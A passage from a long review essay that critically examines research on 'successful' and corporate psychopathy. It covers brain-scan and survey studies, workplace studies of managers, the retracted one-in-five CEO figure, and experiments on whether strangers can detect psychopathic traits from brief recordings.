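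The first sample was 80 adults, with an average age of 22, who had been in an exclusive relationship for at least six months. The second was 64 undergraduates. The researchers treated a lasting relationship or a place at university as evidence of success. The undergraduates completed the LSRP, which measures primary psychopathy (callousness and manipulation) separately from secondary psychopathy (impulsive and antisocial tendencies). The couples completed a questionnaire with nine statements about psychopathy that produce a single score. The table shows the correlations with gray matter density after controlling for gender.

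| Sample and measure | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 80 adults in couples, overall psychopathy | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 64 students, primary psychopathy | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 64 students, secondary psychopathy | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Both samples, using the students' primary score | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Only the students' correlations for primary psychopathy and the two pooled correlations were statistically significant. The pooled correlation on the left side could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.50. Results also differed clearly between the two samples. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the couples' questionnaire had poor reliability.

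Compensation is a change over time, so even a large and precise correlation would not establish it. One scan cannot show whether the gray matter became denser as the person learned to control impulses or had been that dense since childhood, as moderated expression would allow. The studies measured neither self-control nor harm, so nobody knows whether the students with denser gray matter behaved any better. Both samples also included only people the researchers classed as successful, so there was no unsuccessful group for comparison.

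Several studies of offenders have found the opposite pattern, with less gray matter in the left prefrontal cortex among psychopaths. Lasko and colleagues suggest that prisoners differ from students in drug abuse, trauma and criminal history. That is plausible, but if so, the contrast may have little to do with psychopathy. Repeated scans of the same people, along with records of how they behaved, would be a much better test.

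### Jobs and leadership

Few of these researchers looked at whether people with psychopathic traits rise in status. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014) studied this directly in *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*. In January 2013 the magazine *Scientific American Mind* published an article, "Wisdom from Psychopaths", and invited its readers to take an online test. The researchers analyzed 3,388 responses. The test was a 56-item version of the PPI-R, which gives separate scores for fearless dominance (close to boldness), self-centered impulsivity (close to disinhibition) and coldheartedness (close to meanness).

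Fearless dominance correlated at 0.15 with the number of leadership positions a person had held, compared with 0.09 for self-centered impulsivity and 0.05 for coldheartedness. People who had been managers scored 0.36 of a standard deviation higher on fearless dominance than people who hadn't. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of the managers scored above the average non-manager. The two groups scored almost the same on coldheartedness, at 17.0 and 16.8.

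Income followed much the same pattern. It rose slightly with fearless dominance (0.06), fell with self-centered impulsivity (−0.15) and had almost no relation to coldheartedness (−0.01). Callousness, the trait most relevant to this subject, seems to have had little effect on income in this survey.

The 87 people in dangerous jobs such as policing, firefighting and the military scored higher than the others on all three parts of the test, by 0.57 of a standard deviation on fearless dominance and 0.47 on coldheartedness. The survey was taken at only one time, so it cannot show whether fearless people choose such work, employers prefer them, or the work makes people calmer and more detached.

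The survey's sample is a serious weakness. The respondents were readers of an article about the wisdom of psychopaths who volunteered to have their own psychopathic traits tested, and they scored about one standard deviation above the usual average. The researchers did not ask about age, although older people have had more time to hold leadership positions. They also defined management broadly enough to include heading a group project, and 63 percent of respondents said they had been managers. The survey records whether people held such positions, while workplace studies examine how well people perform in them.

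### A scale for successful psychopathy

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure successful psychopathy directly instead of combining a general psychopathy score with a separate record of success. They wrote 100 statements and asked 16 academic experts to assess a sample of them. They then tested the statements on about 400 British adults and kept 54. These measure callous-unemotional traits, manipulation, social potency (influence over others), confidence, decisiveness and stress immunity. Another 309 people completed the scale along with existing psychopathy questionnaires and measures of success.

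Total scores correlated at 0.61 with boldness on the TriPM, 0.36 with meanness and 0.21 with disinhibition. They also correlated at 0.38 with expected success and 0.20 with socioeconomic status. The correlation with expected success is partly built in, because people who agree with confidence items such as "I am successful in life" and "I feel I have achieved a lot" are likely to be optimistic about their future.

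The scale's total score is also a problem because it adds together qualities that do not usually occur together. In the first sample, callous-unemotional traits had almost no correlation with social potency (0.07) or confidence (−0.05). Based on the averages in the second sample, a person with the lowest possible score for callousness, an average score for manipulation, and scores one standard deviation above average on the other four parts would total roughly 17 points above average, when the standard deviation is 20. A warm, calm, persuasive person could therefore score high on successful psychopathy.

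The most recent test has the same difficulty. Wallace, Cunningham and Fido (2026), in *Successful Psychopathy Predicts Variation in Ambition and Motivations for Life Success*, gave a 30-item version to 224 British adults recruited through the researchers' professional networks. Of these, 83 percent were women. After allowing for age and sex, the scores explained 12 percent of the variation in career ambition and 9 percent of the variation in how much people valued status and wealth. They did not predict how much people valued family or contributing to society.

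The ambition measure was unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge, and the link with wealth is partly circular because one of the scale's items is "I am motivated by financial gains". Wanting status is also different from having it. Wallace, Cunningham and Fido nevertheless propose studying the scale as a screening test for job applicants, who, unlike the volunteers, would have a reason to hide their callousness. They describe the scale as unrelated to disinhibition, although the 2025 correlation of 0.21 was statistically significant.

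### The boldness dispute

Most of the evidence for success in these studies concerns boldness, and psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues think some psychopathic traits are useful in everyday life, and name the psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam among those who disagree. If boldness is not part of psychopathy, the success found in these studies may have little to do with psychopathy.

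Managers in the survey scored 4.96 points higher than non-managers on the whole test, so by that measure they had more psychopathic traits. About three-quarters of the difference (3.80 points) came from fearless dominance, and only 0.25 points came from coldheartedness. Someone who doesn't count fearless dominance as part of psychopathy would therefore conclude that managers were barely more psychopathic than non-managers.

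The 2025 data are consistent with this. Bolder people tended to expect more success (r = 0.56), while meaner and more disinhibited people tended to expect less (r = −0.25 and −0.36). Boldness and meanness correlated at only 0.19 in that sample, so bold people were only slightly more likely than others to be callous.

Defenders of boldness as part of psychopathy can still argue that psychopathy without it looks much like antisocial personality disorder. Boldness was also somewhat correlated with other psychopathy measures in the 2025 data, including interpersonal manipulation (0.27). Defenders can cite a study that estimated the fearless dominance of 42 American presidents, up to George W. Bush, from personality ratings by biographical experts. Presidents with higher estimates did better on overall leadership, communication and crisis management. But this is also evidence about boldness, and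 it does not show that the better presidents were callous.

Defenders could also argue that the combination matters, because a callous person who is bold may get further than one who is shy. To test this, researchers would have to compare bold, callous people with equally bold people who are not callous. Boldness is enough to explain the success unless the callous group rises further, in which case callousness also contributes. The correlations from the magazine survey and the 2025 scale are not enough to test this, because each involves only one trait.

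## Workplace studies of managers with psychopathic traits

Workplaces are well suited to studying whether callous people pass as decent ones. Most surveys ask people only about themselves, but at work, bosses, colleagues and subordinates observe a person for years, and companies record their opinions. Few companies allow psychologists to do this research, because they fear lawsuits, breaches of privacy and embarrassment.

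Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) gained access to company records for *Corporate Psychopathy* because Paul Babiak already worked as a consultant to seven companies in the United States, the smallest with 150 employees and the largest with over 40,000 worldwide. The companies knew that he was interested in problem employees. In return for access, he agreed to keep the data confidential and to tell nobody at the companies exactly what he was studying or what he found.

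### Scoring 203 managers

The sample was 203 people whose employers had picked them for management training. Their average age was 46, and 78 percent were men. Most were already managers, including 51 vice presidents and 21 presidents or chief executives of companies or divisions. The companies had marked about 42 percent of them as "high potentials", people they thought could rise much further.

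Babiak interviewed each person, watched them in meetings, talked to their supervisors, peers and subordinates, and read their personnel files. In some cases he gathered information over two years. He then scored them on the PCL-R, leaving out two items that did not apply (a varied criminal record and revoked parole or similar release) and scaling the rest up to the usual 40 points.

Four-fifths of the managers scored between 0 and 3. The average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders. But eight (3.9 percent) scored 30 or more, the usual cutoff for psychopathy, and one other scored at least 25. The highest score was 34.

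To compare the managers with the public, Babiak and colleagues multiplied the managers' scores by 0.6 to convert them to the 24-point scale of a shorter version of the checklist. On that scale, 5.9 percent of the managers scored 13 or more, a level that some researchers treat as possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 percent of an American community sample. The managers' average was still slightly lower than the community's, at 2.17 against 2.67, because most managers had few psychopathic traits.

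Eight managers out of 203 give only a rough estimate of how common such managers are. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 8 percent, and this sample was not random. Some of Babiak's consulting work was with teams that had low morale or were not working well together, so his clients may have had more than their share of difficult managers. He also scored the checklist alone, although he discussed some cases with Hare and another psychologist.

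### Good presenters and poor colleagues

The companies had collected their own ratings for many of the managers. In a "360-degree" assessment, five to ten people who work with a manager, usually chosen by the manager, rate him or her anonymously. Babiak and colleagues had these assessments for 140 people, and for 130 they also had a performance appraisal, usually written by the person's immediate boss. The table shows how the ratings correlated with total PCL-R scores.

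| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Babiak and colleagues combined the first three ratings into a measure of charisma and presentation, and the last three into a measure of responsibility and performance. Psychopathic traits accounted for 16 percent of the variation in the first measure and 45 percent in the second. Higher scores on the part of the PCL-R that covers charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation predicted both better presentation and worse performance. Once the analysis allowed for the overlap between traits, coldness and lack of remorse did not improve the predictions.

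The nine people who scored 25 or more had a less flattering profile than the correlations suggest. Colleagues rated them above the other managers on communication but below them on everything else, including creativity and strategic thinking.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the large negative correlations. First, they are based on ranks, and most of the sample scored between 0 and 3, so much of the pattern must come from small differences between people whom nobody would call psychopathic. Second, Babiak interviewed managers' colleagues before scoring the managers, and some of those colleagues may also have filled in the 360-degree forms. A manager with a bad reputation could then get both a high PCL-R score and a low teamwork rating because of the same colleagues' opinions.

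### Who was fooled

These results are often taken as evidence that psychopathic managers hide what they are like. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX*, published in 2026, says they may bully others while appearing charming to their superiors. If so, we would expect superiors, but not subordinates, to think well of them.

Babiak's data don't fit that description very well. The same colleagues rated both communication and teamwork, and they thought the high scorers presented well but worked badly with others. Both opinions may have been correct. The management style rating covered sensitivity to other people and the teamwork rating covered sharing credit, so the colleagues do not seem to have mistaken these managers for kind ones. The managers' immediate bosses also gave them lower appraisals.

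The companies' choice of future leaders is better evidence that someone was misled. Managers with high PCL-R scores got worse reviews, which should have made companies less likely to mark them as high potentials, but PCL-R scores were unrelated to that status. Babiak and colleagues think the managers manipulated the people who made these decisions. They also suggest that executives rely on "gut feel" to spot a leader and then ignore bad reviews, which could happen without any manipulation. Some people told Babiak that their company had procedures for problem employees but did not use them effectively. During the study, companies put two of the high scorers on probation, and both took legal action.

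In these cases, the companies already had evidence of the managers' bad conduct and gave it little weight. Callousness that nobody has noticed is a different problem, and this study could hardly have found it because Babiak relied heavily on what colleagues told him. A callous manager whom everyone believed to be kind would probably have received a low score.

### Getting to the top

Babiak and colleagues' data do not support a link between psychopathic traits and rank. The correlation between PCL-R score and position was 0.02. Four of the nine people who scored 25 or more (44 percent) were vice presidents or directors, compared with 45 percent of the whole sample. Psychopathic traits seemed neither to help these people nor to hold them back. Babiak and colleagues nevertheless concluded that most of the high scorers held high-ranking executive positions, and The Psychologist, a British Psychological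 Society publication, likewise reported that high scorers tended to hold higher positions.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 samples. People with stronger psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and were slightly less effective as leaders. They were also moderately less likely to lead in the style called transformational, which means inspiring and developing one's followers. Even a correlation of 0.10 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader would mean that only about 53 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathic traits were above average in becoming leaders.

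The results differed by sex. In men, psychopathic traits had weak positive correlations with becoming a leader and being effective. In women, they were almost unrelated to becoming a leader and correlated negatively with effectiveness. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers suggested that people penalize women for behavior that they accept in men. Many measures of leadership are ratings by other people, so a double standard could produce this difference even if men and women led equally well.

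In Medical Xpress (2018), Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. In the SPSP post, the researchers said that organizations were failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. Both conclusions can be true because psychopathic men were slightly more likely than other men to become leaders, and they would be less likely if companies screened for callousness successfully.

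Most of this research measures people who already hold their positions, and having power may change how people behave. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by comparing personality tests that students took before starting their careers with how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people had gained no more power than others, regardless of their sex, their ethnicity or the culture of their organization. Extraverted people had gained more.

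The disagreeable people in the study were more aggressive and domineering at work, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. The two effects canceled out. Disagreeableness is close to meanness but milder than psychopathy, so these findings may not apply to people at the extreme. The study's result for extraversion fits what surveys have found about boldness. *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace* (Smith, 2013), a study of 312 adults, likewise linked boldness to leadership activities but not to misconduct at work.

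Neither Landay's pooled results nor the 14-year follow-up suggests that deceit is a reliable way to get ahead, but the idea that it helps callous people rise is still common. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace*, published in 2025, states that skill at deceit and manipulation lets psychopathic people climb within organizations, which may be true of some careers. (The "Dark Triad" is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a cynical willingness to manipulate others.)

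### Doing the job

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples with 43,907 people. Psychopathy correlated at −0.10 with job performance, after correction for the unreliability of the measures. At that correlation, about 47 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathy scores would perform better than average. The correlation with counterproductive behavior, such as theft, abuse and unexcused absence, was only 0.07, compared with 0.25 for Machiavellianism and 0.43 for narcissism.

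Oddly, psychopathy had the weakest link with misconduct, which may be due to the samples. Of the 146 samples with data on performance or misconduct, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. The main measure of psychopathy was a scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, an old clinical questionnaire. The scale also picks up family conflict and trouble with authority. Police forces use this questionnaire to screen recruits, who have good reason to give reassuring answers. Scores in these samples varied about a quarter less than in the group the test's developers used as a standard, which tends to make correlations smaller.

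Psychopathy was less strongly linked to misconduct in jobs that carried authority. O'Boyle and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who gain authority may be those who can suppress or hide the damaging side of their personality. But complaints were one measure of misconduct, and subordinates may be reluctant to complain about someone with power over them. The researchers treated the finding as tentative, and their authority category included police and prison officers as well as managers.

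Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, combined 166 samples, totaling 49,350 people, from studies published between 2008 and 2024. People with stronger psychopathic traits did their jobs substantially worse, gave colleagues less voluntary help and did more to harm their organizations. The size of these effects varied with people's age, time at the organization and level in the hierarchy.

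Most of the effects were stronger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and antisocial side, than for primary psychopathy, and secondary traits were mostly responsible for the overall results (Hedrih, 2026, *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*). This fits the surveys in which callous people with good self-control were less likely to break the law. A callous employee who is organized and reliable may get a decent appraisal, because appraisals mostly assess the work.

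Roth and Klehe write that psychopathy "reduces" performance, but their data are correlational. Bad treatment at work could make people more hostile, for example, or supervisors could give low ratings to people they dislike.

### Investment returns

In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2018) estimated the psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian tendencies of 101 hedge fund managers from their nonverbal behavior in interviews. They compared these estimates with the funds' returns from 2005 to 2015, a measure of performance that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Managers with stronger psychopathic tendencies earned lower returns, and those with stronger narcissistic tendencies earned lower returns for the amount of risk they took.

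The returns are an objective measure, but the psychopathy scores are subjective judgments of how the managers behaved in an interview. The researchers did not have personnel files or reports from colleagues. They found only that managers who behaved like psychopaths on screen made less money for investors. Separate experiments have tested how well strangers can judge psychopathy from a recording.

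Hedge funds usually charge a yearly fee on the money clients invest, as well as a share of the profits, so a charming manager who attracts a lot of money can become rich even while investing it badly. Martin, the sales director, also did well at his clients' expense, but he did it by stealing.

### Effects on staff

For *Corporate Psychopaths, Bullying and Unfair Supervision in the Workplace* (2011), the management researcher Clive Boddy surveyed 346 white-collar workers in Australia. Those who worked with managers they described as psychopathic saw much more bullying and were more likely to say that their supervisors were unfair and uninterested in their feelings. In a survey of 304 people in Britain, he found more conflict and lower well-being where employees reported psychopathic managers. Employees in these workplaces also behaved worse themselves, which suggests that a callous manager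 can affect an organization beyond his own conduct.

Boddy's questionnaire covers the charm, deceit and callousness in Factor 1 of the PCL-R. Jones and Hare (2016), in *The Mismeasure of Psychopathy*, objected that it leaves out the impulsive and antisocial half of the condition and so does not measure psychopathy. Boddy has defended the questionnaire by arguing that criminal items such as juvenile delinquency do not belong in a measure for use in companies, and that his items are close to Cleckley's criteria, on which many other measures rely.

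Jones and Hare have a good case against using Boddy's scale to estimate how many managers are psychopaths, since a vain, dishonest person with a stable life could score high on it. But a scale that measures callousness is suitable for studying how callous managers affect their staff. Hare had a stake in the dispute, because he and Babiak had developed a competing questionnaire for businesses, the B-Scan.

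A more serious problem with Boddy's surveys is that the same employee describes both the manager and the consequences. An employee who is unhappy at work for other reasons may rate the manager more harshly, and one bullied by the manager will call that manager callous. The survey would then show a strong correlation between the two even if psychopathic traits did not cause the harm.

Most later studies have the same weakness. Mathieu and Babiak (2016), in *Corporate psychopathy and abusive supervision*, found that employees who rated their supervisors as more psychopathic also rated them as more abusive, were less satisfied with their jobs and reported a stronger intention to leave, though many people who think about leaving stay. *When it's not safe to be me*, a 2023 study, cites evidence that employees with more psychopathic supervisors report more distress and emotional exhaustion. Its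 own results suggest that this is partly because these employees feel less able to be themselves at work.

Researchers could reduce this problem by having some team members rate the manager and others report on their own well-being. They could also use records of resignations and sick leave. Neither method would identify a manager whose staff had not noticed his callousness, so these studies show the damage done by managers whose staff dislike them, but reveal little about managers who hide their callousness well.

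*Extreme Managers, Extreme Workplaces* is based on seven interviews about six managers whom the researchers classed as corporate psychopaths. Only one of the six had gone to prison for what he did. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study in which researchers applied the PCL-R to six chief executives from major corporate scandals, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. All of them except Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had been convicted. The researchers concluded that a company's weak ethical controls encouraged the chief executive's worst tendencies, and that he then weakened the controls further.

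The researchers picked these executives because of the scandals, so anyone scoring them already knew how their careers had ended. Scoring executives from similar companies without scandals would show whether the traits were unusual.

### The one-in-five claim

Hare accidentally helped start public interest in psychopathic executives. In 2002, after a talk to the Canadian Police Association, he answered a question by saying, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The questioner turned out to be a journalist, and the international media picked up the story.

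The best-known statistic on the subject dates from September 2016, when newspapers reported that one in five chief executives was a psychopath. The figure came from a talk by Nathan Brooks, a doctoral student at Bond University in Australia. According to The Independent, he presented the research, conducted with Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom, at the Australian Psychological Society's congress in Melbourne and suggested that companies screen employees for personality as well as skills.

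HR Grapevine's *1 in 5 CEOs are psychopaths, claims report* (2016) describes a study of 261 senior professionals in supply chain management in the United States, not a sample of chief executives. It reports that 21 percent had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits and compares this with the rate among prisoners. But prison figures are usually based on the PCL-R cutoff, and a high level of some traits is not the same as reaching that cutoff. If 21 percent of Babiak's managers had reached it, the number would have been about 43 instead of eight.

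A week after the talk, Brooks and Fritzon published a review article in *Crime Psychology Review* that suggested the same figure. The journal retracted it in June 2017. Retraction Watch (2018) reports that a doctoral student at another university had found sentences in the article that resembled a passage in her dissertation describing an existing theory. Fritzon, who had been an examiner of that dissertation, said she had mixed up pages from it with pages from Brooks's thesis and paraphrased the wrong student. She apologized, said that Brooks had done nothing wrong, and sent the journal a corrected version. The retraction notice gives almost no explanation.

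The copied text does not affect whether the one-in-five figure is right, but later accounts have obscured this. Discover's *Inside the Brain of Your Psychopathic Boss* says that the study "has been retracted" and that the true rate is probably lower. The rate may well be lower, but the reasons are that the study sampled supply chain professionals and used a looser standard than a PCL-R diagnosis. Discover's range for businesses, 3 to 12 percent with the highest figure for chief executives, is still several times its estimate of 1 percent for the general population.

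In *Problem personalities in the workplace*, the Bond University researchers cautioned that very little research had tested how much psychopathic traits help people in business, despite the idea's popularity in the media. The article introduced the Corporate Personality Inventory, a questionnaire for use in companies.

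## Experiments on how well other people detect callousness

The colleagues who rated Babiak's managers had seen how the managers treated people, but strangers have only a person's face, voice and manner to go on. To test how much strangers can tell from these, psychologists show volunteers a recording lasting from a few seconds to a few minutes, called a thin slice, and ask them to rate the person in it. They then compare the ratings with the person's PCL-R score or questionnaire answers.

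Manson and colleagues use a model from the psychologist David Funder to explain when people can judge a personality trait accurately. The person being judged must do something relevant to the trait while the judge is there, and the judge must notice it and interpret it correctly. On this account, callousness is hard to judge because a short chat with a stranger rarely gives anyone an occasion to be callous.

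### Ten seconds of a prison interview

Katherine Fowler, Scott Lilienfeld and Christopher Patrick published the best-known of these experiments in 2009, in *Detecting Psychopathy From Thin Slices of Behavior*. They cut clips of 5, 10 or 20 seconds from videotaped PCL-R interviews with male prisoners in Florida. Some clips had only sound, some only video and some both. The clips came from at least ten minutes into the interview and left out any talk of crimes, so the men mostly spoke about family, friends, work and school. Forty students read a one- or two-sentence description of psychopathy and rated how well each man fitted it, from 1 to 7.

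Accounts of the sample differ. *Current Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2013) describes 96 maximum-security inmates. Ten Brinke, Porter and colleagues, including Fowler, Lilienfeld and Patrick, reused the recordings in *An Examination of the Communication Styles Associated with Psychopathy* (2017), which describes 100 volunteers at a medium-security federal institution. The difference in numbers is easier to explain than the difference in security level. The students saw 90 clips of the three main lengths, each of a different man, plus six clips of 2 seconds, which would account for the 96.

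Ten Brinke's team could analyze 88 of the clips. Eighteen of the men in those clips had scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The students' average ratings correlated at 0.23 with total PCL-R scores, 0.35 with Factor 1 and 0.26 with Factor 2.

The experiment became known because students judged the 5- and 10-second clips more accurately than the 20-second ones. This suggested that people have a quick sense for psychopaths that weakens with longer exposure, perhaps because the charm starts to work. But the students saw a different group of only about 30 men at each length. In groups that small, one correlation would have to be about 0.5 and the other about zero for the difference to be statistically significant. Ten Brinke and colleagues call the finding provisional.

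The PCL-R scores also came partly from the same interviews as the clips. The raters had seen each man's manner as well as his files, and Factor 1 includes charm. The experiment therefore tested whether a few seconds of an interview predict the score a trained rater gives after seeing the whole interview, which is easier than predicting how the man treats people outside it.

Other work with taped interviews suggests that observers mostly pick up on a person's manner. In *The Interpersonal Measure of Psychopathy*, Zolondek, Lilienfeld and colleagues had observers watch PCL-R interviews with 93 male prisoners and rate how each man behaved toward the interviewer. The ratings correlated with total PCL-R scores, but they were more closely related to interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, than to coldness or an antisocial lifestyle.

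### Smiles and angry words

To find out what the students had reacted to, Ten Brinke's team measured how strongly each behavior correlated with the men's PCL-R scores and with the students' ratings. A behavior that correlates with both is a useful cue, while one that correlates only with the ratings is misleading.

A coder who did not know the men's scores recorded expressions and hand movements in more than 17,000 video frames. A computer program counted words of different kinds in the transcripts. The table shows the results for Factor 1.

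| Behavior | Went with higher Factor 1 scores | Went with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles that crinkle the eyes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand gestures while talking | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile words, such as "hate" or "liar" | Yes | Yes |
| Few "ums" and "ers" | No | Yes |

The students therefore used three helpful cues and one misleading one, smooth speech. They took it as a sign of psychopathy, as many people would, but in these clips it wasn't.

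In clips where men smiled with their eyes, those with higher Factor 1 scores used more angry words. In the other clips, Factor 1 scores had no relation to angry words. A man who smiles warmly while talking about liars and people he hates may plausibly be failing to hide his callousness. A direct test found no significant evidence that the students reacted to this combination, although the researchers argue from a further analysis that they did.

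This evidence is weak because the test of the combination used only about 40 clips and the researchers examined many cues. A 1978 study also found that psychopathic young offenders smiled less than other offenders. It is also unclear why the men smiled. About 71 percent of people can produce an eye-crinkling smile when they aren't happy, so the men may have been faking friendliness. They may equally have been enjoying an interview that made other prisoners nervous, which would fit the trait view, or the thought of fooling the interviewer.

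These cues show that a man is lively, cheerful and hostile in his choice of words, but they don't directly show indifference to other people. The callous surgeon who keeps every rule would be unlikely to speak with hostility about anyone on camera, so a judge relying on these cues would probably miss her callousness.

### One judge and forty judges

The correlations of 0.23 and 0.35 are for the average of 40 students' ratings. A single student did worse. Suppose a rating has three parts: whatever is visible of the man's psychopathy, a mistaken impression that most viewers share, and the quirks of one viewer, who may have been tired or reminded of someone she knew. Averaging 40 ratings leaves the first two parts unchanged, but the quirks mostly cancel out, so their variance falls to a fortieth.

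The agreement between the students makes it possible to estimate how much a single judge loses. For overall psychopathy, the average of the 40 ratings had a reliability of 0.95, so another 40 students would have produced nearly the same averages. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one judge from the reliability *R* of the average of *k* judges:

reliability of one judge = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

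With *R* = 0.95 and *k* = 40, the result is 0.95 / (40 − 39 × 0.95) = 0.32. Accuracy is proportional to the square root of reliability, so a typical student's accuracy was about 0.23 × √(0.32 / 0.95), or 0.13. The same calculation for the two factors gives the other estimates in the table.

| What the students judged | Average of 40 students | One student (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall psychopathy | 0.23 | 0.13 |
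| Factor 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Factor 2 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Adding more judges would not help much. Even if averaging removed every judge's individual quirks, the panel's accuracy for overall psychopathy would be only 0.24. The differences between the men's average ratings already came almost entirely from impressions the students shared, and most of what they shared was unrelated to the men's PCL-R scores. Broad agreement that someone is charming, kind or sinister is therefore weak evidence that he is.

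*Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* (2021) reports the accuracy of individual judges directly, and the results are close to these estimates. In the first experiment, 89 American adults rated photographs of 30 men, who were prisoners, nurses or other members of the public. Interviewers had already scored the men on a shorter version of the PCL-R. The average judge's ratings correlated at 0.12 with Factor 1 and 0.10 with Factor 2. In the second experiment, 126 Australian students saw 12 men, each posing six emotions and a neutral face, and the average correlation for psychopathy was 0.11.

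Individual Australian students ranged from −0.68 to 0.76, but this range isn't good evidence that some people are unusually good at spotting psychopaths. With only 12 faces, someone guessing at random has about one chance in three of landing above 0.3 or below −0.3, and among 126 people who all guessed, the best and worst would be near 0.7 and −0.7. Students who did better on an intelligence test were somewhat more accurate, but those who were good at recognizing emotions in faces were not.

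The photographs also produced a strong halo effect, in which an impression of one trait influences impressions of others. Differences between the men accounted for 7 percent of the variation in the Australian students' ratings of psychopathy, but only 2 percent after allowing for the students' ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. For manipulativeness, the share fell from 20 percent to 3 percent. The students seem to have formed a general impression of a face as pleasant or unpleasant and inferred specific traits from it.

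### Women offenders

Gillen, Bergstrøm and Forth (2016), in *Individual Differences and Rating Errors in First Impressions of Psychopathy*, ran a similar experiment with women. Sixty-seven students watched 10-second clips of 22 women in a remand facility talking about their family history. Correlations between the students' average ratings and the women's PCL-R scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.24, depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant.

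This does not show that women conceal psychopathy better than men. One woman's file was incomplete, and with the remaining 21, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so even the 0.35 from the men's clips would have fallen short. Gillen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that only one rater scored each woman on the PCL-R.

The students linked psychopathy to violence more closely than the women's own reports supported. Their ratings of how psychopathic and how violent each woman seemed correlated at 0.85, but the women's PCL-R scores correlated at only 0.43 with the violence they reported from the past year. Gillen's team explain this with error management theory, which holds that people tend to overestimate threats because treating a dangerous person as harmless is usually more harmful than treating a harmless person as dangerous. They add that the students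 may have misunderstood what psychopathy is.

Women were no more accurate than men, but accuracy did vary with personality. Agreeable students who reported little antisocial behavior of their own were more accurate about Factor 1 traits. Sociable, calm students who lived less impulsively were more accurate about Factor 2. These differences appeared only when the students rated traits that the researchers had described to them. No personality trait predicted accuracy when students simply rated how psychopathic a woman was, which is closer to how people form impressions in everyday life.

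### Students meeting for the first time

Manson's team ran a similar experiment outside prison. They filmed 105 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 35 groups of three strangers, who could talk about whatever they liked. The students also completed the LSRP, which scores primary (callous) and secondary (impulsive) psychopathy separately. Another 108 students each watched the first 90 seconds of three conversations and rated the nine speakers on a version of the same questionnaire. Some heard the full sound, some heard nothing, and some heard the voices through a filter that removed the words but kept the pitch, loudness and rhythm.

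The judges detected primary psychopathy only with full sound, and then only slightly. When a student's own score was one standard deviation higher, judges' ratings were 0.10 of a standard deviation higher. This link fell just short of significance once the analysis allowed for ethnicity. Judges rated white and partly white students as more psychopathic than others, although the two groups' own scores did not differ significantly, and averaging ratings cannot remove an error that judges share. For secondary psychopathy, the link was significant only with the filtered sound, perhaps because impulsive people speak louder or in a distinctive rhythm.

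These results conflict with those from the Florida prisoners, whom students judged more accurately when they saw pictures without sound. Manson's team suggest that visible signs may be clearer at the high levels of psychopathy found in prisons, and that a few seconds of monologue may reveal less than a conversation. The results may also differ because the effects are small and chance can easily change them.

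Before watching, the judges answered questions about whether most people are honest and well-meaning. When they watched with full sound, the more trusting judges made larger errors in judging the students with the highest primary psychopathy scores. Manson's team link this to evolutionary ideas about cheats who prosper among trusting people.

However, distrustful judges may not have been more perceptive. On average, judges rated the students' primary psychopathy at 2.36 on a four-point scale, while the students rated their own at 1.90. Someone who suspects everyone will be nearly right about the few people who are highly psychopathic. Manson's team think that distrustful people overestimate psychopathy in most others, while trusting people underestimate it in the few who have a lot of it. Empathy did not make judges more accurate either, and in the silent condition the more empathetic judges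 were less accurate.

The study judged viewers' accuracy by what the students said about themselves on a questionnaire. If a student hid his callousness on the questionnaire as well as from the other students, viewers who thought he was kind would be counted as correct. The study can therefore show only whether strangers notice callousness that people will admit to.

Meeting in person did not help people detect callousness much. In *The Social Salience of Students’ Sub-clinical Psychopathic Personality*, Satchell and Pearson put new psychology students at a British university in circles of five or six on the second day of term and asked 101 of them to rate one another on qualities such as confidence, honesty, greed and patience. Most had first spoken to one another that week or had never spoken. Their ratings were related to the students' self-reported boldness and disinhibition on the TriPM,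 but not to their self-reported meanness.

Funder's model would predict this result. A bold student looks relaxed in a room full of strangers, and an impatient one fidgets or interrupts, but a mean student has had little chance to be mean by the second day of term. Satchell and Pearson also point out that manipulation works best when nobody notices it. Lack of opportunity and concealment would produce the same result, so the study cannot show whether the mean students were concealing anything.

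### Friends and roommates

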